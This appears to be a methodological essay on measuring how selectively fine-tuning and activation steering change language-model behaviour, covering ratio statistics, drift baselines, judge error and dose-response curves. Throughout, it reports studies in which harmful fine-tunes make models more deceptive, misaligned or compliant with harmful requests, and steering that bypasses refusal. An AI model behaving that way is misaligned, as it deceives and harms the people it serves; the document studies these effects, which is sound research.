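The failures were also spread unevenly across techniques. Fine-tuning failed in 10 of 72 attempts to raise a trait, and examples in the prompt failed in 8 of 48, compared with 2 of 48 for system prompts and 4 of 72 for reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning did not raise neuroticism in any of the three models. In Qwen3.5-9B, examples in the prompt failed to raise a quarter of the traits, including agreeableness and caring about the user, possibly because a model trained as an assistant already scores high on them. A comparison of techniques should use only the traits that every technique raised, and should report the failure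 rates beside the ratios. Otherwise, failing on the difficult traits could improve a technique's score.

### A pass mark of 2

*Criterion E3 — Selectivity*, part of a set of standards for experiments that intervene on a model's components, proposes a T/O of at least 2. The off-target task should be related to the target but computationally distinct, and the unmodified model should do about equally well on both. Researchers should apply the intervention at the same strength to both tasks and publish both results with the ratio.

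The reporting rules are sensible, and a ratio near 1 is a useful warning that an intervention may have no specific effect. The threshold of 2 is harder to defend. Models A, B and C all pass it, so it doesn't separate B from the less selective C. A model with a T of 80 and an O of 40 would also pass, while one with a T of 3 and an O of 2 would fail, even though it changes other behaviour far less.

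Whether an intervention passes can also depend on its strength. The uncorrected steering directions of Pan and colleagues had a ratio of 0.95 at the lowest strength and 1.92 at the highest, so slightly more strength might have made them pass without making the directions any better. With the correction, the ratios at the five strengths were 1.5, 2.2, 1.8, 5.8 and −11, so the steering would fail, pass, fail, pass, and then get a negative score because spillover had dropped below 50%. Much of this variation is probably noise, but a pass mark applied to a single measurement would treat it as a real difference.

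Whether a result meets the criterion also depends on the scale. The earlier example, with a ratio of 5.0 in percentage points but 0.96 in log-odds, passes comfortably on the first scale and fails on the second. "The same strength" in the criterion also means applying one intervention equally to two tasks. This doesn't make two training methods comparable if one has taught its task more thoroughly.

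### Uncertainty in a ratio

A ratio is most unstable when its denominator is close to zero. For T/O, this happens when a fine-tune has little spillover, which is the result a researcher hopes for.

Suppose the target rate changes by T = 40 percentage points (standard error 3) and one off-target rate changes by O = 2 points (standard error 1.5). The estimated T/O is 20. But O is only 1.3 standard errors from zero, so the data are compatible with no spillover, in which case the ratio would be infinite.

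Fieller's method gives a confidence interval that takes this into account. It tests each possible value r of the ratio by asking whether T − rO is compatible with zero, and keeps the values that pass. If the errors in T and O are independent and roughly normal, the 95% set contains every r for which

(T − rO)² ≤ 1.96² × (s_T² + r²s_O²),

where s_T and s_O are the standard errors. If T and O come from the same repeated training runs, their errors may be correlated, and the formula needs an extra term for their covariance.

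In the example, the set consists of all values above 7.9 and all values below −42. It is easier to interpret through the inverse ratio, O/T, for which the same method gives an estimate of 0.05 and an ordinary interval from −0.02 to 0.13. The two results contain the same information. Spillover is at most about an eighth of the on-target change and may be zero. The negative values cover the possibility that the off-target rate fell slightly.

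The spillover ratio O/T is therefore better to report whenever training clearly worked, because its denominator is then safely above zero. It has no such advantage for a weak fine-tune. If T were 3 with a standard error of 3, and O were unchanged, Fieller's set for O/T would contain every real number, correctly reflecting that the measurements provide no information about selectivity.

*A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) explains that any method that can't produce unbounded limits may miss its stated confidence level by an arbitrarily large amount. Many researchers find unbounded limits strange and prefer methods that always return two finite ones. According to *Ratios* (2007), the confidence set is bounded exactly when the denominator's confidence interval excludes zero. The method that allows unbounded limits assumes that an estimate can fall on either side of zero,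 so it suits signed changes better than an average of absolute values.

### An inconclusive selectivity test

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a ratio only when the interval for its denominator excludes zero. For one experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf used a difference instead.

Nadaf tried to remove a model's tendency towards misalignment without removing its ability to write a convincing villain. The method found a direction in the model's activations that separated a misaligned speaker from an aligned one, removed the part it shared with depicting bad characters, and edited the weights at three layers so that their output had no component along what remained. Nadaf measured the tendency by how much more probability the model gave to misaligned answers than to aligned ones, on a logarithmic scale, and used a similar measure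 for the ability to depict bad characters. Selectivity was the average drop in the tendency minus the average drop in this ability.

The target measure fell by 0.23 and the ability to depict bad characters fell by 0.46, for a selectivity of −0.23 with an interval from −0.84 to 0.35. The point estimate suggests that the edit did more damage off target than on target, but the interval includes both a much worse result and a moderately selective edit, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the edit was selective.

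Even this interval is probably too narrow. The 195 test items for the target came from 75 distinct prompts, and the 120 items for depicting bad characters were 24 items, each in five framings. Answers to near-identical prompts tend to agree, so they carry less information than the same number of independent answers. When Nadaf recalculated the result by distinct prompt, selectivity was −0.30 and the interval was wider. The result no longer supported the claim, drawn from the item-level analysis, that any selectivity was too small to matter.

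The test could detect changes, because deleting the main direction for depicting bad characters reduced that ability by 0.80 and the target measure by only 0.05. But the edit under study was very weak: fine-tuning the same model on harmful advice had raised the target measure by about 30, over a hundred times as much as the edit lowered it. An edit this weak should show a selectivity difference near zero, however selective it would be at a useful strength.

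A denominator that only just satisfies Nadaf's rule can still give a very uncertain ratio. In another experiment, Nadaf prevented a harmful fine-tune from changing weights along eight directions that earlier harmful fine-tunes had used. This lowered the misalignment measure by 0.541, while blocking eight random directions lowered it by 0.149, giving a ratio of 3.6. The interval for the random directions ran from 0.014 to 0.289, which excludes zero. Dividing 0.541 by the ends of that interval gives ratios of 39 and 1.9, even without allowing for uncertainty in the 0.541.

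## What besides the trained behaviour can move off-target scores?

An off-target score can change for reasons unrelated to the behaviour that a fine-tune teaches. Almost any further training changes a model somewhat. It can also make the model less competent, and the judge may misread the resulting answers. All of these effects change O, and some also change T.

### Drift

Hunter and colleagues measured how far a model moves when its training targets no trait. They built three datasets in the same way as their trait datasets, but designed them to bring out "nothing in particular", and fine-tuned a copy of each of their three models on each dataset. In Qwen3.5-9B, this neutral training shifted traits about half as far as typical spillover did.

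They also estimated drift by averaging the change in a trait over all the fine-tunes that targeted a different trait. The table compares the two estimates for three traits of Qwen3.5-9B, on the logit-z scale.

| Trait | Average over other fine-tunes | Neutral data |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Caring about the user | −0.99 | −0.34 |

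Both kinds of training moved these traits in the same direction, but neutral data moved them only a fifth to a third as far. Across all 24 traits and three models, the two estimates correlated at 0.46, so they measure partly different things. One possible reason is that neutral answers resemble what the model would have written anyway, whereas every trait dataset contains answers that express something strongly.

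Drift accounts for much of the apparent spillover. Hunter and colleagues predicted each fine-tune's effect on each off-target trait from the average change in that trait under all the other fine-tunes. This prediction doesn't depend on which trait the fine-tune was meant to teach, yet its correlation with the actual spillover was 0.58. Predicting from the neutral fine-tunes gave a correlation of 0.34. The best predictor, the effect of the same fine-tune on the other two models, reached 0.71.

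In Qwen3.5-9B, drift points towards the base model, the version before assistant training. Across the 24 traits, drift had a correlation of 0.88 with the difference between the base model and the assistant. Hunter and colleagues suggest that arbitrary fine-tuning undoes some of the character that assistant training gave the model. Part of the correlation arises because both quantities subtract the assistant's score, so an error in that score shifts both in the same direction. The correlation was still 0.72 after controlling for the assistant's starting level, which makes the explanation plausible for this model.

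A return to the base version can't fully explain the off-target movement, though. In an earlier experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base, which is already a base model, on 24 traits and recorded how its internal activations shifted on 50 neutral prompts. The shifts were in broadly similar directions (the cosine was positive for all 276 pairs of fine-tunes), and a single shared direction made up about half the length of each shift.

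The model that writes the training answers can also shift off-target scores. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on answers from three other models, none of them prompted to show a particular trait, and checked whether Llama's traits moved towards those of the model that wrote the answers. The correlation was strongest when Qwen3-8B had written the answers (0.90) and weaker when GPT-4.1-mini had (0.71). With answers from Nemotron-120B it was only 0.38, which they judged to be no better than chance. Llama's starting scores enter both sides of this comparison, which inflates all three figures. Even so, if one model writes the cooperative answers and another writes the spiteful ones, the two fine-tunes could differ partly because different models wrote their training data.

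Drift also depends on the training objective. According to *Objective Matters* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on harmless tasks caused modest shifts on tests for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy, most of them within the margin of error. Two other objectives caused virtually no measurable shift. One adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model's predictions, and the other, ORPO, trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

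### Four baselines

T and O are measured relative to the starting model, so they include every change made by training, whatever its cause. Using a trained control as the baseline can remove more of the changes unrelated to the trained behaviour.

| Baseline | What it removes | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Behaviour that was already there | Drift, effects of the prompts and the writer, lost ability |
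| Model trained on neutral data | Drift from training as such | Effects of the target's subject and format |
| Model trained on the same prompts with harmless answers | Drift, and effects of subject and format | Any good behaviour that the harmless answers teach |
| Model trained on harmless but odd data | Drift, and the reaction to unusual text | Effects of the target's subject and format |

A trained control removes drift only if its training has the same length, learning rate and objective as the fine-tune under test. Ideally, the same model writes both sets of answers.

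It also helps to compare the starting model with itself, which Kaplan (2026) calls a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Two independent samples of answers from an unchanged model should show no difference, so any difference they do show is due to chance. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses the same check and reports a noise floor of about 1.4% for an untrained model, or one misaligned answer in 72.

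**Matched harmless answers.** Domingues and colleagues provide the largest set of matched controls, training a second model on the same prompts with good answers for 12 of their 13 harmful datasets. The average shift over the eight EMERGE behaviours, as a share of headroom, was 0.233 for the harmful fine-tunes and −0.023 for the controls. Training on those subjects in that format alone therefore produced almost no misalignment.

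Harmful training raised deception by 0.429, while the controls lowered it by 0.114, a drop that the average hides. Training on good answers apparently made the models somewhat more honest. The gap of 0.543 between harmful and control training therefore measures the effect of bad answers in place of good ones, which is larger here than the 0.429 effect of bad answers compared with no training.

The thirteenth dataset, insecure code, has a looser control that shares fewer than 5% of its prompts. When Domingues and colleagues trained Ministral-3-14B on this control, which contains only secure code, the model shifted by 0.275 on average. No other control produced an average shift above 0.090, and six of the eight models shifted by less than 0.275 on average under harmful training. They treat this as a possible confound, since some of insecure code's effect on Ministral may come from training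 on any code.

**Harmless but odd data.** Harmful training sets are also unusual, and a model might react to the strangeness. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two harmless but strange datasets devised by other researchers. One has 5,000 exchanges expressing unpopular tastes in art, music and architecture. The other has 200 factual answers on scatological topics such as manure and medical stool samples. They collected 150 answers to each of the eight standard questions.

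| Training data | Coherent answers (of 1,200) | Misaligned | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes | 918 | 54 | 5.88% |
| Scatological answers | 1,039 | 47 | 4.52% |

These rates are close to the 4.01% that Kaczér and colleagues measured after training on deliberately misaligned code. Gupta and colleagues conclude that studies of emergent misalignment should compare their results with a baseline of this kind. They don't give Llama's rate before training, so the exact increase is unknown. The two rates are too close for the difference to mean much, although the first dataset is 25 times as large as the second.

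Subtracting 5 points for oddness would make sense when studying how much harm comes from the harmfulness of the data, but not when measuring selectivity. If a developer fine-tunes a model to have unusual tastes and it starts giving dangerous advice, the dangerous advice is spillover even if the training data were harmless.

### Subtracting drift from O

With a trained control C, the drift-corrected change in an off-target behaviour b is

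[s_b(M′) − s_b(M)] − [s_b(C) − s_b(M)] = s_b(M′) − s_b(C).

The starting model cancels, so correcting for drift amounts to using the control as the baseline. O is then the average size of these differences. The subtraction has to come before the averaging, as an invented example shows (in percentage points):

| Behaviour | Change in fine-tune | Change in control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | +10 | +6 | +4 |
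| Refusing harmful requests | −2 | −8 | +6 |
| Hedging | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Average size | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The fine-tune differs from the control by 4 points on average, and it protected refusals that ordinary training would have eroded. Neither average reveals this on its own, and a researcher who subtracted one from the other would get 5 − 5 = 0 and wrongly conclude that all the spillover was drift.

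T needs the same correction, because drift can also move a model toward the fine-tune's target. Qwen3.5-9B tends to claim sentience more often after almost any trait training, so if a fine-tune is meant to teach that claim, some of its T comes from drift.

The choice of control can greatly change the estimated off-target effect. Hunter and colleagues found that training models to be cooperative raised their compliance with harmful requests by 0.84, averaged over three models. If the drift figures for Qwen3.5-9B applied to all three, subtracting the average shift over other fine-tunes would leave 0.28, while subtracting the shift from neutral data would leave 0.69. The first result suggests that cooperation training specifically causes about a third of the extra compliance, and the second suggests that it causes most of it.

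I would expect the truth to lie between them, since each control errs in a known direction.

Subtracting the average over other fine-tunes removes too much, because that average includes real spillover wherever many traits push a behaviour the same way. It also puts the typical fine-tune's corrected spillover near zero by construction. Subtracting the shift caused by training on neutral data probably removes too little, because neutral data moves the model less than trait training does.

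Subtraction is also unreliable near a ceiling. If an off-target rate starts at 40%, rises to 80% in the control and reaches 95% in the fine-tune, drift accounts for 40 of the 55 percentage points, leaving about a quarter of the rise. In log-odds, drift accounts for 1.79 of 3.35, leaving almost half.

Finally, drift is sometimes part of what a comparison should detect. *Objective Matters* suggests that a penalty on moving away from the starting model prevents drift. If so, that is an advantage of the method, and subtracting a separate control for each method would hide it. Two methods should therefore share one baseline. Scores used to decide on a release should include drift, because it affects users too.

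### Lost ability

A model that has become less competent can look less safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 harmful or unsafe prompts. One task was ARC, a set of school science questions with single-letter answers. After training on it, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model mostly answered the safety prompts with single letters too. Llama Guard, a model trained to flag unsafe content, labelled many of these answers unsafe, even though a single letter gives the user no harmful information.

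Some tests can't distinguish lost ability from changed behaviour, even with a perfect judge. In EMERGE, an answer counts as a hallucination if it contradicts a reference answer, so a model that has forgotten a fact scores the same as one that has started making facts up. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured ability separately, using ARC, GSM8K (mathematics) and IFEval (instruction following). They flagged any model whose average ability score fell by more than 5 percentage points while its misalignment rose.

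Two models crossed that threshold. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.67 points and had the largest average shift. Gemma-3-4B lost 5.85 points, but its shift was less than half as large and close to that of Gemma-3-12B, which lost no points. Domingues and colleagues accept that lost ability may explain part of Ministral's score. Lost ability is unlikely to explain most of it, because Ministral also shifted by 0.644 on abusive content and 0.462 on anti-human sentiment, and forgetting facts doesn't make a model write abuse.

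Two further checks also suggest that loss of ability explains little of the shift in scores. Across all the fine-tunes, it correlated only weakly with the four behaviours that EMERGE scores against a reference answer. The largest correlation was 0.27 in absolute value, for hallucination. The matched controls and the harmful fine-tunes also had nearly the same ability after training (the controls gained 0.14 points and the harmful fine-tunes lost 1.36), but shifts on those four behaviours averaged −0.023 for the controls and 0.261 for the harmful fine-tunes.

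### Answers that the filter drops

The coherence filter, the usual remedy for rambling answers, introduces its own bias. Suppose a starting model gives 100 coherent answers, of which 10 are harmful. After fine-tuning, it still gives the 10 harmful answers but rambles on 40 of the prompts it used to answer harmlessly. The filter drops those 40, leaving 10 harmful answers out of 60. The measured rate rises from 10% to 16.7%, so O is 6.7 points even though no answer became harmful. If the rambling had replaced the harmful answers instead, the rate would have fallen.

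This could matter in practice, because the share of coherent answers fell by 26.5 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and by 23 in Ministral. Domingues and colleagues tested for the bias by recalculating every shift using only the items to which both the starting and the fine-tuned model gave scoreable answers. In the example, this gives 10 out of 60 both before and after fine-tuning, so the false spillover disappears. In their data, the recalculated shifts correlated at 1.00 with the originals across 752 combinations of model, dataset and behaviour.

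That is good evidence that the filter doesn't distort the comparisons. But a correlation can't detect a bias that inflates every shift by the same proportion, and neither version covers the prompts on which the fine-tuned model rambled. Reporting the range of possible rates would make this gap visible. For the model trained on unpopular tastes, 54 of 1,200 answers were coherent and misaligned, and the filter dropped 282. The misalignment rate over all 1,200 answers is therefore between 4.5% and 28%, depending on how many of the dropped answers count as misaligned.

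Filters often remove more than rambling answers. Before calculating misalignment rates, Dubiński and colleagues excluded answers that consisted of code or, in the experiment with poisonous fish dishes, recipes. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* describes a similar rule for code and clear refusals. Such rules suit a study of misalignment, but a study of selectivity should count misplaced code and recipes in O, or at least report them as a separate rate.

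### Judges, thresholds and formats

Gupta and colleagues also scored the same answers in several ways, varying the judge, whether a score of exactly 30 counts as misaligned, and whether to use the judge's most likely score or the probability-weighted average of its scores. The third dataset in the table contains answers from a model that Kaczér and colleagues had trained on legal data.

| Training data | Judge and score used | 30 counts | 30 doesn't count |
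|---|---|---|---|
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini, most likely score | 9.62% | 3.72% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 5.88% | 5.88% |
| Unpopular tastes | GPT-5 mini, single score | 12.87% | 8.02% |
| Scatological answers | GPT-4o mini, most likely score | 6.78% | 3.15% |
| Scatological answers | GPT-5 mini, single score | 7.18% | 5.18% |
| Legal data | GPT-4o mini, most likely score | 42.00% | 26.87% |
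| Legal data | GPT-4o mini, weighted average | 32.71% | 32.71% |

For the model trained on unpopular tastes, the same answers give a rate of 3.7% or 12.9%, depending on whether scores of exactly 30 are counted. The difference is large because judges often give round numbers, and many answers score exactly 30. A weighted average is almost never exactly 30, which is a good reason to use one.

The models' rankings are more stable than their rates. Domingues and colleagues recalculated their results with 15 combinations of coherence and misalignment thresholds, and the order of the eight models changed by at most a swap between neighbours. Their two judges also ranked the models identically. But using the judge's most likely score, the legal model's rate is 7.2 times that of the model trained on unpopular tastes if a score of 30 doesn't count as misaligned, and 4.4 times if it does.

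The format of the test can also change off-target scores. Kaplan reports that Dickson (2025) fine-tuned nine open models on insecure code and found misalignment in 0.68% of answers, compared with 0.07% before training. Asking for answers in a structured data format doubled the rate. The format resembles the cues that bring out conditional misalignment, since structured data looks more like code than prose does.

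Kaplan found an even larger effect from whether the model reasons step by step before it answers, a setting that many researchers don't mention. With reasoning on, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful behaved no differently from one trained only on correct advice, but the same weights showed a clear shift with reasoning off. Filling the reasoning phase with meaningless text seemed to hide about half as much of the shift as real reasoning did, although Kaplan calls this estimate less certain. Measuring O only with reasoning on would have made the fine-tune look almost perfectly selective.

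### Which errors cancel

Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge is good enough for detecting change, because its biases cancel if they are the same before and after training. This is partly right. With h and f again the shares of harmful and harmless answers that the judge flags, and r the true rate of harm, the measured rate is

p = f + (h − f)r.

A change in this rate no longer contains the first f, but it is still scaled by h − f. What cancels after that depends on the comparison:

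| Source of error | O of two fine-tunes on the same test | T compared with O |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed share of false alarms (f) | Cancels | Cancels |
| Fixed sensitivity (h − f) | Cancels in their ratio | Cancels only if both tests have the same sensitivity |
| Judge's accuracy changes with training | Remains, unless it changes equally in both | Remains |
| Drift or lost ability | Cancels in their difference if equal in both | Remains |

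In both comparisons, the difficult case is a judge whose accuracy changes because the fine-tuned model writes differently, as with the single-letter answers.

Suppose 5% of answers are harmful both before and after training, and the judge flags 90% of them both times. It also flags 2% of harmless answers before training and 10% afterwards, because the model's new style causes more false positives. The measured rate of harmful answers rises from 6.4% to 14%, so O is 7.6 points even though the model is no more harmful.

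*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the standard correction, which reverses the formula above:

r = (p − f) / (h − f).

Researchers estimate h and f from a sample of human-labelled answers. With the right values for each model, the correction gives 5% both before and after training. If researchers estimate h and f only on the starting model and reuse them, the corrected rate after training is 13.6%. O is then 8.6 points, a larger error than with no correction.

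*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's accuracy can vary this much between the models it judges. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions, h − f (with h and f now referring to correct and incorrect answers) was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B. In one subject, reusing one model's values for the other gave a confident result with the wrong sign. The gap may be smaller between a model and a light fine-tune of it, since these were two different models.

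A full correction of T and O needs four labelled samples, one from each model on each test. It also works only for fairly large changes. If the judge's true false-alarm rate is 5%, estimating that rate from 100 harmless answers gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which is about as large as O for a selective fine-tune.

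## What does a full dose-response curve add?

A single pair of T and O describes one model at one strength. A dose-response curve plots a measured change against a dose, the training quantity that the researchers vary. Plotting one curve for T and another for O shows whether spillover grows along with the on-target change or appears only at higher doses, which a single ratio can't show.

### Potency and efficacy

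Dose-response curves come from pharmacology, where laboratories usually summarise each curve by its half-effect dose, or EC50. The Assay Guidance Manual's *Assay Operations for SAR Support*, a chapter in a handbook for drug-discovery laboratories, defines it as the concentration that gives 50% of a compound's maximal response. Laboratories usually estimate it by fitting an S-shaped curve with four parameters:

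y = b + (t − b) / (1 + (EC50/d)^h),

where d is the dose, b and t are the lower and upper plateaus, and h sets the steepness.

The half-effect dose measures *potency*, or how little of a drug produces a given effect. *Efficacy* is the largest effect the drug can produce at any dose. *Pharmacological principles of intravitreal drug therapy and their implications for clinical practice* points out that people often confuse the two. The Merck Veterinary Manual's *Log-concentration vs response curves* shows the difference with three drugs. Two of them reach the same maximum, but their half-effect concentrations are 10 and 100, so they are equally efficacious and the first is ten times as potent. The third also has a half-effect concentration of 10 but a lower maximum, so it is as potent as the first drug and less efficacious.

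Spillover can likewise be small for two reasons. The off-target behaviour may need a higher dose than the target, in which case further training will increase it. Or it may level off at a low rate, in which case further training will add little to it. A single measurement of O can't distinguish these cases.

The selectivity index compares potencies by dividing the half-effect dose for the unwanted effect by the half-effect dose for the wanted one. For anticancer peptides, researchers divide the half-effect concentration in normal cells by that in cancer cells, and often regard values above 10 as meaningful, according to *Aquatic-derived antimicrobial peptides and their strategically modified analogues as prospective anticancer therapeutics*. For drugs that act on two types of receptor, the Pharmacology Education Project considers selectivity clinically useful only when the ratio is 100 or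 more.

### Two curves ten doses apart

Suppose that a fine-tune has these responses, with both behaviours starting at zero and able to reach 100%:

T = d / (1 + d) and O = d / (10 + d).

| Dose d | T | O | T/O |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 1.0% | 9.2 |
| 1 | 50.0% | 9.1% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 50.0% | 1.8 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 90.9% | 1.1 |

The half-effect doses are 1 and 10, so the selectivity index is 10 for the whole experiment. The ratio T/O, however, falls from about 9 to about 1 as the dose increases. Judging by this ratio, a researcher who trained lightly would call the method highly selective, while one who trained heavily would call it barely selective.

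The general formula explains the fall. If the two curves have maxima T_max and O_max and half-effect doses A and B, then

T/O = (T_max / O_max) × (B + d) / (A + d).

At very low doses, the ratio approaches (T_max/O_max) × (B/A), which combines efficacy and potency. At very high doses, it approaches T_max/O_max, and the difference in potency disappears. In between, it depends on the dose at which the researcher happened to stop.

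The selectivity index B/A has the opposite weakness, because it ignores efficacy. If O were 0.1 × d/(1 + d), T would be ten times O at every dose, but both half-effect doses would be 1. The index would therefore also be 1, the lowest score for a method with any preference for its target. The index is informative only alongside the maximum values of T and O.

### Removing the dose

The two curves can be combined into one that doesn't mention the dose. The first formula gives d = T/(1 − T), and substituting this into the second gives

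O = T / (10 − 9T).

The trade-off curve shows how much spillover accompanies each level of on-target change. In the example, spillover is 9.1 points at 50% on-target change, 47 points at 90%, and 91 points at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore adds almost as much spillover as going from 0% to 90%. A developer could use the curve to decide when to stop training, but neither half-effect dose shows this trade-off directly.

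The curve also helps explain why an index of 10 may not be enough. With an index of 100, the curve becomes O = T/(100 − 99T), and reaching 90% on target produces an off-target effect of only 8.3 points.

In this example, the off-target odds are always a tenth of the on-target odds:

O / (1 − O) = (1/10) × T / (1 − T).

Comparing odds would therefore give the same answer at every dose. This holds only because both curves in the example have the same steepness and reach 100%, so it isn't a general argument for using odds.

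The main advantage of the trade-off curve is that it doesn't depend on how dose is measured. Suppose a researcher measures dose as the square of d instead of d. Half-effect doses of 1 and 10 become 1 and 100, so the selectivity index rises from 10 to 100 even though the models are identical. The trade-off curve stays the same because each model still has the same T and O.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) intervened on the first eight layers of Chameleon-7B at 11 strengths, including zero, and tested two reasoning tasks with 250 questions each. Accuracy on the navigation task had fallen by 24.8 percentage points at a strength of 0.6 and changed by at most another 5 points at higher strengths. Accuracy on logical expressions stayed level or improved throughout. The contrast therefore didn't depend on a lucky choice of strength, although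 any improvement on logical expressions would still count towards O.

### What can serve as the dose

Fine-tuning has no natural equivalent of a drug's concentration. Researchers can vary several quantities, and each traces a different curve.

| Dose | Advantage | How it can distort the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Saved checkpoints from one run supply many points | Later steps count for less if the learning rate falls during training |
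| Learning rate | The training examples stay the same | High values can damage the model |
| Adapter scale | One trained adapter supplies every point | The intermediate models never occurred during training |
| Share of target examples | Resembles real, mixed training sets | The other examples also affect what the model learns |
| Number of target examples | Shows how much data the behaviour needs | More examples usually mean more steps |
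| LoRA rank | Shows the effect of the adapter's capacity | Rank can change what the model learns as well as how much |

Adapter scale takes the least compute to vary of these. Researchers multiply the trained addition by a factor γ, so the weight matrix becomes W₀ + γ(α/r)BA. Setting γ = 0 gives the starting model, and γ = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* uses a similar multiplier for steering and summarises the response by its rank correlation with dose. That correlation shows whether the effect rises with dose but not where it levels off.

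The share of harmful examples in the training data is an imperfect measure of dose, because the same share can have very different effects depending on the examples chosen. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), training on one selection of 5% of the harmful data produced a misalignment rate of about 20%, while another selection of the same size produced up to 60%. If a researcher draws new examples for each point on a curve, some of the curve's shape may reflect which examples were drawn rather than how many.

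The number of trained weights is even less reliable. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code in two ways, with the same examples and number of steps. A rank-32 LoRA adapter produced misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, while training all the weights did so 0.3% of the time. Full fine-tuning isn't always the weaker dose, since it produced a rate of about 19% on bad medical advice. Training more weights therefore doesn't simply move a model further along one curve.

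For these reasons, a half-effect dose of 300 steps means little by itself. Drug potency is also relative, according to Pelikan's *Pharmacology Glossary* (1995), and researchers can measure it only against a standard preparation, normally with a new dose-response curve in each experiment. The selectivity index also depends on experimental conditions. *Effective Drug Concentration and Selectivity Depends on Fraction of Primitive Cells* calls the usual index very imprecise because half-effect concentrations depend on how many cells the experiment starts with.

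Trade-off curves help check the choice of dose. If runs that vary the steps and runs that vary the learning rate fall on the same trade-off curve, steps and learning rate probably change only strength. Otherwise, at least one of them also changes selectivity.

### A ratio on both sides of 1

*Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) shows that a ratio measured at one dose can be misleading. Researchers usually calibrate steering strength on single chat questions, but the steered model may later work as an agent, taking several steps and calling tools. A common summary of the difference is the gain, which is the effect in the agent setting divided by the effect in chat. A gain above 1 suggests that the agent setting amplifies steering, and one below 1 suggests that it weakens it.

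Pinto steered models towards refusing requests ("induce") or away from refusing them ("bypass"), using about 200 test items in both settings and a range of doses. In all five cases that Pinto could score, the gain was above 1 at one dose and below 1 at another.

| Model and direction | Gain over the tested doses | Half-effect dose in chat | Half-effect dose as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, induce | 0.07 to 1.11 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
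| OLMo-2-7B, bypass | 3.88 to 0.59 | 17.9 | 12.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, induce | 2.01 to 0.91 | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, bypass | 2.61 to 0.87 | 17.0 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, induce | 10.05 to 0.84 | 33.0 | 20.6 |

The large gains have the same explanation as the high T/O at low doses in the worked example. Qwen2.5-7B needs less steering as an agent, so a weak dose already works there but does almost nothing in chat. At high doses, both settings approach their maximum and the gain shrinks. A difference in potency alone would bring the gain down to 1 but not below it, so the curves must also differ in something else, such as slope, starting level or maximum.

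Llama needs a higher dose as an agent than in chat, while Qwen2.5-7B (induce) needs a lower one. Someone who saw only Llama's gain at a dose of 9 (1.00) and Qwen's at a dose of 53 (1.04) would conclude that the two models responded alike.

When comparing half-effect doses across models, ratios are safer than differences. In a sixth usable case, Gemma-3-12B, the half-effect dose fell by 886 units between chat and agent, compared with 12 for Qwen2.5-7B (induce). But Gemma's doses ran up to 4,096, and the two shifts are nearly equal as proportions. The half-effect dose as an agent was 62% of the chat value for Gemma and 63% for Qwen.

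Pinto's claim is narrow. The gain is correct for the dose at which it was measured, and the earlier study that used it had stated its dose. The results don't show that steering fails to transfer to agents. In three of the five cases, Pinto's test rejected the hypothesis that the agent curve is simply a shifted copy of the chat curve. The estimated size of a shift varied up to threefold depending on the formula used to fit the curve, so only its direction is well supported. Only Llama's half-effect dose clearly rose, and the interval for that rise included zero under a stricter rule for excluding high doses.

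These cases compare one behaviour in two settings, while T/O compares two behaviours, but the same arithmetic would apply to any pair of behaviours with different half-effect doses.

### High doses that break the model

Another of Pinto's cases shows how a fitted curve can produce a spurious result. When OLMo-2-7B was the agent, the response to steering towards refusal rose to 0.995 at a dose of 30 and then dropped to about zero at 43. But only 23% of the model's outputs were coherent at a dose of 30, and only 1% at 43.

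The program fitted the drop as the main feature of the curve and placed the half-effect dose at 37.1, between the two. This looked like a rise of 20.4 from the 16.7 measured in chat, the largest upward shift in the study. But the dose at which the observed responses first reached one half fell by 3.6. Pinto excluded the case rather than treat −3.6 as the corrected value, because the two estimates of the shift had opposite signs.

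Dropping the broken outputs doesn't fully solve this. In *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026), stronger steering moved the target measure further, but at the highest dose only 72% of the answers in one experiment and 77% in another were parseable. The highest-dose point on each curve therefore reflects only the parseable answers, with the same risk of bias as after a coherence filter.

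In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) limited the dose instead. For steering, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 in steps of 0.05 and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. For reinforcement-learning runs, they used the latest checkpoint that stayed below fixed limits on incoherence.

Excluding doses at which the model becomes incoherent is sensible, but it changes what efficacy means. The reported maximum is then the largest effect the model can show while still coherent, which may be well below the plateau. A half-effect dose calculated from that maximum depends on the coherence limit as well as on the behaviour. The limit should therefore be the same for T and O, and a plot of coherence against dose would show how close each point is to collapse.

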